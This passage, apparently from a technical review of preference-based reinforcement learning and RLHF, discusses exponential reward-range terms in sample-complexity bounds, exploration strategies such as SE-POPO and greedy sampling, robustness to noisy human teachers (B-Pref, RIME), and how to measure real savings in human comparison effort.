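As the gap grows from 2 to 8, p(1 − p) shrinks by a factor of 313. The larger difference in speed partly offsets this, but the information still falls to a twentieth. The person picks the worse clip about once in 3,000 comparisons at a gap of 8 and about once in 8,100 at a gap of 9, so telling these two gaps apart would take thousands of answers.

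Near-ties aren't always informative. With a single feature, the most informative gap in reward is about 2.4, where the person picks the better clip 92% of the time. With several features, a near-tie can be informative because two clips can differ greatly and still be about equally good. For example, a choice between a fast, noisy run and a slow, quiet one shows how the person weighs speed against quietness.

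Many proofs allow for the worst case, in which every comparison is as lopsided as possible. They use the constant

κ = 2 + exp(R) + exp(−R),

which is 1/(p(1 − p)) at the largest possible gap, R. For R = 8, κ is about 3,000. If each step can earn between 0 and 1, clips of 25 steps, the length Christiano and colleagues used for Atari, give R = 25 and a κ of 72 billion. A bound that includes κ therefore grows exponentially with the reward range.

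### Replacing the weaker response

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this exponential growth comes from earlier online RLHF methods themselves, not just from loose proofs. Some of those methods compare a response from the current language model with one from the starting model. As training goes on, the current model wins nearly every time, and the comparisons no longer show how to improve it.

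The SE-POPO algorithm periodically replaces the opponent with its newest policy. Suppose the best policy is 8 reward points better than the starting model, and each interval produces a policy whose win rate against the current opponent is within 5 percentage points of the best policy's. The best policy beats the starting model 99.97% of the time, so the first new policy wins about 95% of the time, which puts it 2.9 points ahead of the starting model. Repeating this shrinks the best policy's lead over the opponent from 8 points to 5.1, then 2.2, then 0.5. If the starting model remained the opponent, getting within 0.5 points of the best policy would require measuring win rates to within about 0.02 percentage points.

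Earlier methods add an exploration bonus for responses that might have a high reward, while SE-POPO's bonus depends on how likely the policy is to beat the opponent. Since this probability can't exceed 1, assuming that a response is 20 points better instead of 8 barely raises it. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a line of work that also measures regret in terms of preferences to avoid the exponential term.

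Chen and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons grows at most in proportion to

d R⁷ / ε²,

where ε is the acceptable shortfall in reward. Their main proof assumes that the preference probability itself is linear in d known features. The advantage over an exponential bound appears only when the reward range is large. From R = 2 to R = 8, R⁷ grows 16,384-fold and κ only 313-fold. From 8 to 32, R⁷ again grows 16,384-fold, but κ grows about 26 billion-fold.

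In practice the gains were modest. Chen and colleagues trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters in three rounds, using a simplified exploration bonus and a reward model as the judge. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate was 40.1% for SE-POPO, 38.2% for XPO (an optimistic method), and 36.1% for DPO without an exploration bonus. When the training judge scored responses to new prompts, the three methods were within one percentage point of each other.

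### Guarantees for agents in an environment

A robot has to reach the states shown in a clip before it can record that clip for comparison. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) separates this exploration from the collection of human answers. Its algorithm first learns a model of the environment without any reward. It then repeatedly looks for two policies whose average features differ most in directions that earlier pairs haven't covered, and runs each policy once. People answer all the comparisons at the end, and the recordings can be reused to learn other rewards based on the same features.

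Zhan and colleagues assume that the reward is linear in known features, so a program that has covered every feature direction can predict the reward of behaviour it has never seen. This assumption explains the apparent conflict between their result and the Pong experiments of 2017, in which comparisons collected at the start failed to cover the task. The two policies are also hard to find in practice. Wu and Sun (2023) point out in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* that standard planning methods can't find them, even in small environments with a finite number of states.

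Wu and Sun's own algorithm pairs the newest policy with the previous one, and requests a human comparison only when the uncertainty about the reward is above a threshold. To measure this uncertainty, it repeatedly draws two reward functions at random from those that fit the answers so far, and averages the difference between their predicted reward gaps for the pair. Like information gain, this rule skips pairs that are ties under every plausible reward function. A higher threshold reduces the number of comparisons but increases regret, and Wu and Sun prove that their trade-off between the two is close to the best possible.

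Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also explore by drawing random rewards. In each round, their algorithm draws a reward from a bell-shaped distribution around the current estimate, trains a policy to maximise it, and compares that policy's behaviour with the previous policy's. A second version collects pairs in batches, so several people can answer at once, and uses optimal design to choose which pairs to show. In their experiments, this version performed about as well with significantly fewer comparisons.

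All three proofs assume a linear reward. The last column of the table ignores constants, logarithms and some other factors, such as episode length.

| Source | Main assumption about the environment | What grows | Growth for an average loss of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | The program can learn an accurate model without rewards | Comparisons | κ²d² / ε² |
| Wu and Sun | Transition probabilities are linear in known features | Rounds, with questions in only some of them | κd⁶ / ε² |
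| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | An algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any given reward | Rounds, in the version without batches | κd³ / ε² |

With ten features, d⁶ is a million and d³ is a thousand. The omitted factors can be just as large. For example, Zhan and colleagues' bound also grows with the fifth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 32, not counting the increase in κ. Zhan and colleagues reduce the dependence on total reward by having people compare single actions instead of whole trajectories, because one action usually changes the outcome much less than a whole trajectory does.

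### Finding the winner of every pair

D-optimal design reduces uncertainty about the weights as a whole, and the related G-optimal design reduces the largest uncertainty about any pair. Zhao and Jun (*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, 2026) argue that both can waste answers when the aim is to predict the winner of every pair in a fixed collection. Suppose the estimated reward gap is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. G-optimal design would concentrate on the first pair because its range is wider. But that range is entirely above zero, so the winner is already clear, while the second pair's winner is still uncertain because its range includes zero.

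Their design therefore divides the uncertainty about each pair by its reward gap, and minimises the largest result:

maximum over pairs z of √(zᵀM⁻¹z) / |θ·z|.

Here M is the information matrix per question. The number of answers needed grows with the square of this ratio, so a pair with half the gap and the same uncertainty needs four times as many. The true gaps are unknown at first, so the program estimates them as it goes. The resulting bound is instance-dependent, meaning it is lower for collections that are easier to sort. Zhao and Jun show that its main term is within a constant factor of the lowest possible for Bradley–Terry answers, though this factor depends on the largest allowed gap. The proof assumes that no pair is exactly tied.

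In Zhao and Jun's tests on real and synthetic preference data, both this method and a simpler greedy one needed fewer labels than existing methods. However, an agent loses little by choosing the slightly worse of two nearly tied behaviours, so ordering every pair correctly may require many human answers that don't improve the agent. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should rank all responses, not just identify the best one.

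### Do language models need deliberate exploration?

Optimistic methods assume that responses of uncertain quality are as good as the human comparisons so far allow, so the language model tries them. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that this can waste comparisons, because each comparison reveals only the difference in quality between two responses.

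In the first example, response A has a reward of 1, and responses B and C have rewards of 0. The optimistic method VPO measures rewards against a baseline, here mostly A, and draws both responses in each comparison from the current policy. With probability 4/9, the first comparison doesn't include A. In that case, VPO estimates the reward of B or C to be as far above A's as possible and almost stops producing A. It then keeps comparing B with C, which gives no information about A. If rewards can range from 0 to 1 and the KL penalty's weight β is 0.1, there is at least a 16% chance that this continues for 11,000 rounds.

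Drawing one response from the starting model would bring A back into the comparisons, but it can cause the problem that Chen and colleagues describe. In a version of Li and Yan's second example, the rewards are 0 for A, 8 for B and 6 for C, and the starting model nearly always writes A. B beats A 99.97% of the time and C beats A 99.75% of the time, so it is hard to learn from these comparisons that B is better than C.

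Li and Yan instead compare responses from two successive policies, and use the latest policy as the baseline for the next update. Their regret grows as

T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

with no exponential dependence on the reward range or on 1/β. For β close to 0, halving the average loss takes about four times as many comparisons, and for β = 1 it takes eight times as many. The proof covers a single prompt with a limited number of responses, and the bound grows with that number. A language model can write far too many different responses for such a bound to be useful.

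Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. Their method has no exploration bonus. It fits a reward R to the answers and makes the probability of each response proportional to

π₀(y) exp(R(y) / β),

where π₀ is the starting model. It then compares a response from this policy with one from the starting model. They prove that regret grows only as log T.

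The proof relies on the KL penalty, which keeps every policy close to the starting model. Wu and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a response's probability can fall by at most a factor of exp(1/β). If the starting model gives a response a probability of 10% and β is 1, its probability stays above 3.7%, so the method keeps sampling it. With β at 0.1, the lower limit is 0.0005%.

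The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Greedy sampling would avoid the problem in Li and Yan's first example, because half its responses come from the starting model, which writes A a third of the time. The second example requires rewards that differ by more than 1, which Wu and colleagues rule out by assumption. The better response therefore wins with a probability p of at most 0.73, so p(1 − p) is at least 0.197. Wu and colleagues' log T bound also includes a factor of exp(1/β), the same kind of exponential term that Li and Yan set out to remove.

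Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, compare the two approaches directly. The bound for greedy sampling is lower than the one for optimism when

exp(2/β) log T < D,

where D is the eluder dimension, a measure of how often a new question can still be surprising after the earlier answers. With 5,000 rounds and D = 100, greedy sampling has the lower bound if β is above about 0.8. With D at one million, the threshold drops to 0.17. Li and Yan report that the best β for OpenAI's InstructGPT was about 0.01 to 0.02, which would require an enormous D. A higher bound doesn't prove that a method performs worse, but a small simulation by Wang and colleagues showed the same switch. Greedy sampling had less regret under a strong KL penalty, and optimism had less under a weak one. The simulation used numerical rewards instead of comparisons.

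The number of comparisons needed also depends on how regret is defined. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, measures regret only by whether the learned reward ranks the best response first, not by whether the policy gives every response the right probability. Under this measure, the total regret of greedy sampling stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. When comparisons are collected in advance, reducing the expected loss from 0.1 to 0.001 takes roughly three times as many comparisons, while the earlier bounds for matching the whole policy require a hundred times as many.

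Kang assumes that the best response is always better than every other by at least a fixed margin. Language models can often phrase the same answer in two equally good ways, which violates this assumption. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) also studies greedy sampling, but assumes that the data vary enough in every feature direction. It notes that this assumption may be too restrictive for RLHF in general.

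### What the bounds can't tell a practitioner

Bounds are more useful for predicting how the number of comparisons grows than for setting a budget, because their constants can be huge. Zhao and Jun use a confidence interval that is valid only once the information matrix is large enough. With ten features, 100 distinct pairs and 95% confidence, this takes at least 65,000 answers, while Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with 700. In the proof by Wang and colleagues, the bound on the average squared error stays above 1 for about the first 6,000 rounds, even with only five candidate rewards and the strongest KL penalty they tested. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for all 5,000 rounds of their simulation.

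The bounds also don't describe how a neural reward model learns. The linear proofs assume that the features are known and fixed, but a neural network usually changes its features during training. Researchers can freeze the network and use its last hidden layer as the features, but with 4,096 units, d³ is about 69 billion. More general proofs replace d with the eluder dimension, which can be very large for flexible models. These proofs also assume that one of the candidate reward functions is exactly right and that training always finds the best fit.

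Human mistakes make lopsided pairs even less informative. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the information from a pair with a gap of 2 falls from 0.105 to 0.067. For a gap of 8, it falls from 0.00034 to 0.0000019, because almost every choice of the worse clip is now a random answer, which reveals nothing about the size of the gap. The pair with a gap of 2 is then about 35,000 times as informative as the pair with a gap of 8, up from 313 times without random answers.

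The proofs also assume that every answer is new evidence, even when a person has answered the same question before. Zhao and Jun's design can use much of a budget on one nearly tied pair, on the premise that most answers will favor the better response. But as with the AI judge that misjudged hidden handles, asking again doesn't correct a mistake the person makes every time.

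## Checking that a saving is real

Most reported savings were measured with scripted teachers, which are programs that answer according to the benchmark's reward. They don't get tired, misread clips or judge by other criteria as people can, so a method that halves the number of scripted answers needed may not halve the number of human ones. Researchers use scripted teachers even when studying how people differ. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) is about learning from users who want different things, but its users are programs. The team altered 16% or 28% of the programs' answers to imitate human error.

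### Teachers with flaws

B-Pref, the benchmark that Lee and colleagues published in 2021, has a simulated teacher whose flaws researchers can switch on one at a time.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stoc | Picks at random, with Bradley–Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Picks the worse clip 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines if both clips earn very little |
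| Equal | Calls a tie if the two totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step only 0.9 times the weight of the next one |

In a 50-step clip, the Myopic teacher places 65% of its weight on the last ten steps. The thresholds for skips and ties rise as the agent improves because they equal 10% of the current policy's average return over the same number of steps as the clip.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and the rebuilt 2017 method on four tasks, with ten runs each. PEBBLE did better on most tasks. Both methods did well with ties and skips but often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers, which give wrong answers. On Quadruped, ties and skips led to better agents than the Oracle's answers did. This may be because the Oracle picks a winner even when the difference is tiny, so the reward model learns too large a gap.

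The ranking of the query rules on Quadruped also stayed the same with an imperfect teacher. Choosing uncertain pairs led to more ties from the Equal teacher than other rules did, but still gave higher returns. Choosing pairs to cover as many different behaviours as possible was no better than choosing at random.

Newer methods did not hold up as well. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested PEBBLE and three of its successors at five error rates, up to 30%. Their own method, also called RIME, filters out suspicious answers. The table shows averages over the error rates, with ten runs at each. The first three rows give returns, and the others give success rates.

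| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 692 | 211 | 584 | 537 | 838 |
| Cheetah | 605 | 341 | 424 | 539 | 602 |
| Quadruped | 209 | 126 | 153 | 140 | 416 |
| Button Press | 50% | 43% | 27% | 43% | 86% |
| Sweep Into | 19% | 16% | 15% | 15% | 52% |
| Hammer | 26% | 11% | 12% | 6% | 42% |

SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net are meant to need fewer answers than PEBBLE, but all three did worse than PEBBLE on every task, although some matched or beat it at low error rates and fell behind as errors became more common. SURF's poor results are easy to explain, since the errors of a reward model trained on wrong answers carry over into the pseudo-labels.

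The ranking of methods can change even when the teacher makes no outright mistakes. On Hammer, Meta-Reward-Net succeeded 67% of the time with the Oracle teacher, compared with 37% for PEBBLE. With the Equal, Skip and Myopic teachers, PEBBLE was ahead by 3 to 9 percentage points. Each figure averages only five runs, which varied widely, so both the reversal and Meta-Reward-Net's lead with the Oracle may be due to chance.

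### Filtering out wrong answers

RIME relies on the fact that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. It has no second judge, but like the method that Ghosh and colleagues use to check an AI judge, it compares D = −ln p with two thresholds, where p is the probability that the reward model gave to the answer.

The lower threshold starts from the answers that the program trusted in the last update. Suppose the largest loss among them was 0.2. The model then gave each trusted answer a probability of at least exp(−0.2) = 0.82, and the opposite answer at most 0.18, which corresponds to D = 1.7. An answer with a larger D is suspect. But D can also be large because the behaviour is new to the model, so the program adds the standard deviation of D, multiplied by a factor that shrinks from 3 to 1 during training. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the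 threshold falls from 3.2 to 2.2. The program therefore keeps every answer to which the model gave at least a 4% chance early in training, and at least an 11% chance later.

The upper threshold is fixed at 6.9, which corresponds to a probability of one in a thousand. The program reverses answers above it and leaves out those between the two thresholds.

A reward model trained on few answers can't detect wrong ones. RIME therefore trains the reward model during the exploration phase to predict the novelty reward, before anyone answers a question. This also lets the agent keep its critic when it switches to the learned reward.

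Cheng and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on Button Press, using 20,000 answers, 30% of which were wrong. PEBBLE succeeded 22% of the time, and the full method succeeded 80% of the time. The success rate fell to 65% without the early training of the reward model, 51% without reversing answers and 35% without the lower threshold.

RIME doesn't recover everything that errors destroy. On Walker, 500 answers gave a return of 806 with 20% errors and 493 with 30%. Doubling the number of answers at the higher error rate raised the return only to 741. Information theory suggests why. If a teacher errs at random at rate e, an answer carries at most 1 − h(e) bits, where h is the entropy of a two-way choice:

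| Error rate | Most information per answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 bits |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 20% | 0.28 bits |
| 30% | 0.12 bits |
| 40% | 0.03 bits |

Raising the error rate from 20% to 30% cuts the limit by a factor of 2.3, so doubling the number of answers can't quite make up for it.

The team also had five students from unrelated fields, who knew only the goal, teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip. RIME learned to do several flips in a row from 100 of their answers and clearly outperformed PEBBLE, although nearly 40% of the answers contradicted a reward function that experts had written. If the contradictions had been random errors, the 100 answers would have held at most 3 bits of information. More likely, many of them came from pairs that were hard to tell apart, or from students who disagreed with the experts' function.

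### Errors with a pattern

Human mistakes depend on what the clips show. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated teachers who err more often when two clips look alike, when one robot uses much more force than the other, or when the reward model can hardly separate the clips. At error rates of 10% to 40%, some of these patterns hurt RIME badly, and methods without any filter did better than RIME in most settings. On Walker, though, RIME did better with force-related errors than with random ones.

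RIME's filter misses errors on close pairs because their D is too low. If the model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, a wrong answer has a D of only 0.69, far below a threshold of 2.2. The filter can catch a wrong key press on an obvious pair, but people err most often on pairs that are hard to judge. Those errors can also change which method looks best, since Driss and colleagues found PB² well ahead of QPA only when the teacher guessed on near-ties.

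Some apparent errors may not be errors. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared people's answers with the true reward on two datasets of a robot hand handling a pen, and found contradictions in 60% and 55% of cases. The paper treats these as noise, but random guessing would contradict the reward only about half the time, so people were probably judging something that the benchmark's reward doesn't measure. A filter can't correct this, and a score based on that reward would penalise an agent for doing what people asked.

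### Trials with people

Hejna and Sadigh had to change their procedure when a person replaced the scripted teacher. Their program chose pairs of clips by ensemble disagreement, and the two clips often looked identical because the robot's joint positions differed only slightly. They added a skip button, showed more random pairs, and let the agent train for longer between sessions.

One expert user then trained agents on four tasks, with two runs per method. Skipped questions counted towards the budget. The few-shot method earned more reward than PEBBLE on the two simpler tasks, which involved reaching a goal position. On the two robot-arm tasks, PEBBLE couldn't learn Window Close at all but made some progress on Door Close, where slamming the arm into the door is enough. On both, the user skipped fewer of the few-shot method's questions and agreed with the true reward more often when answering.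 The prepared reward model sends the arm towards the objects early on, which probably makes the clips easier to tell apart. This advantage wouldn't show up with a perfect scripted teacher, for which every pair is equally easy.

Four users, all familiar with robot learning, also trained a simulated arm to reach a point, giving 48 answers per agent. The few-shot method beat PEBBLE for every user, but its performance declined when fewer than about 75% of the answers agreed with the true reward.

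Pooling answers from several people can help or hurt. In Zhou and Biyik's test with crowd workers, no method predicted the answers well, probably because the workers wanted different things. But Shin and colleagues asked six people to teach an agent to reach the same place in a maze, and the pooled answers trained a better agent than most individuals' answers did. Each person judged 100 random pairs, and the program chose which answers to use. When it chose by ensemble disagreement, the agent scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for training on the true reward. The shared goal probably made the answers compatible, and pooling gave the program more pairs to choose from.

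Showing people each clip's true return can also lead them to answer as a scripted teacher would. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw the return above each animation, as a guide for unclear pairs. Most of them still sometimes preferred the clip with the lower return, because the other one looked clumsy.

Tests with scripted answers can understate how well a method works with human ones. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found that one existing method did much worse with scripted answers, and concluded that the two kinds of answer aren't interchangeable.

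### A fair comparison

A team that wants to know whether a method saves human effort can test it as follows:

1. Give every method the same number of questions. Skipped pairs, answers that prepare the reward model and answers used to tune settings all count.
2. Include random questions as a baseline. Keep the reward model, the learning algorithm and the exploration phase the same, so that only the choice of pairs differs.
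3. Use flawed teachers before involving people. Include random errors, guesses on near-ties and at least one consistent bias.
4. Test several budgets, each twice the last, and plot performance against the logarithm of the number of answers.
5. Repeat every setting with several random seeds, and with several people once the test moves beyond simulation.
6. Have people judge new pairs that played no part in training, including clips of the finished agents.

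If a method always needs half as many answers, its curve on a logarithmic axis is shifted left by the same distance everywhere. Suppose random questions reach 80% success with 1,000 answers, while chosen questions reach 70% with 250 and 82% with 500. A straight line between the last two points on this axis crosses 80% at about 445 answers, so the saving at that level is a factor of 2.2. The saving may be different at 60% or 90%. Small budgets can be particularly misleading when answers are unreliable. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) predicts that noisy answers eventually produce the same trend as clean ones, but only with more comparisons.

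The number of seeds needed depends on how much results vary between runs. Success rates on robot-arm tasks often have a standard deviation of about 40 points. With five runs per method, the difference between two methods' averages then has a standard error of 25 points. Reducing that error to 10 points takes 32 runs per method. If every run uses 500 human answers, comparing two methods takes 32,000 answers, or 44 hours at 5 seconds each. Most teams will therefore have to do most of the repeat runs with scripted teachers, and should state how uncertain their human results are.

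Lee and colleagues report the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the runs. This keeps one unusual run from determining the result, but it can hide failures. If one run in five fails completely and the others are perfect, the interquartile mean is 100%. The share of failed runs should appear next to it.

People differ in speed and consistency, so it helps to have each person try every method. In the user study by Merker and colleagues, each participant answered 20 questions with each of the four versions of the system, rated the workload after each version, and ranked all four at the end. Varying the order from person to person keeps practice and tiredness from favouring one version.

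The human answers used to test a model also need checking. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of AI responses, then judged the same pairs again three days later. When they had called one response only slightly better, their choices were so inconsistent that the team tested its models only on pairs in which one response was much better. Leaving out close pairs makes a test more reliable but also easier, so a team shouldn't expect the same accuracy on those pairs.

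Repeated questions also show how high a reward model can score. Suppose a judge who sees the same pair twice gives the same answer both times in 75% of cases, and errs independently and equally often on every pair. Each answer is then right about 85% of the time, because 0.85² + 0.15² is about 0.75. Even a perfect reward model would match only about 85% of this judge's answers.

Comparing clips of the finished agents is the more direct test, since Zhou and Biyik found that better reward models didn't lead to better agents. The judges shouldn't know which method produced which clip. If people really prefer one agent 60% of the time, a test with about 200 independent comparisons has an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

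### Counting all the costs

If each answer takes 5 seconds, in line with contractors' times in 2017, 1,400 comparisons take 7,000 seconds, or just under two hours. The next table compares this total with those of two hypothetical methods that train equally good agents from half as many answers.

| Method | Usable answers | Questions shown | Seconds per question | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
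| Random pairs | 1,400 | 1,400 | 5 | 1 h 57 min |
| Chosen pairs, slower to judge | 700 | 700 | 10 | 1 h 57 min |
| Chosen pairs, 30% skipped | 700 | 1,000 | 7 | 1 h 57 min |

Neither method saves any human time. The first halves the number of questions but doubles the time per question. The second needs only 40% more time per question, but the time spent on skipped pairs cancels the rest of the saving. If the chosen pairs took 7 seconds each and nobody skipped any, 700 answers would take 1 hour 22 minutes, a saving of 30%.

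Comparing long texts takes far longer than five seconds. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), the median time to compare two stories ranged from 108 to 418 seconds, depending on the person. At those speeds, 1,400 comparisons would take 42 to 163 hours. In *Beyond Labels* (2026), crowd workers took about 20 minutes to read the instructions and answer 50 questions that asked them to select or rank words, or about 24 seconds per question. They earned $12.23 an hour on average. At that wage, halving the 1,400 comparisons would save about $12 for robot clips and $260 to $990 for stories.

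The team also pays for answers it can't use. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 main judgements because of failed attention checks and similar problems, which made each remaining judgement 18% more expensive.

These savings have to outweigh the extra resources the method uses. Choosing pairs can take more computing time than it is worth, as it did for Oh and colleagues, whose training cycles became 20 times slower. Experience in the environment also counts, including any collected before the comparison starts, such as the 1,000 trajectories MoP-RL used to learn its dynamics model. Tuning can use more than all of these. If a team tries five settings with 700 human answers each and keeps the best, it has used 3,500 answers to save 700, and has to reuse the chosen settings on at least four more tasks before it has saved as many answers as it used.
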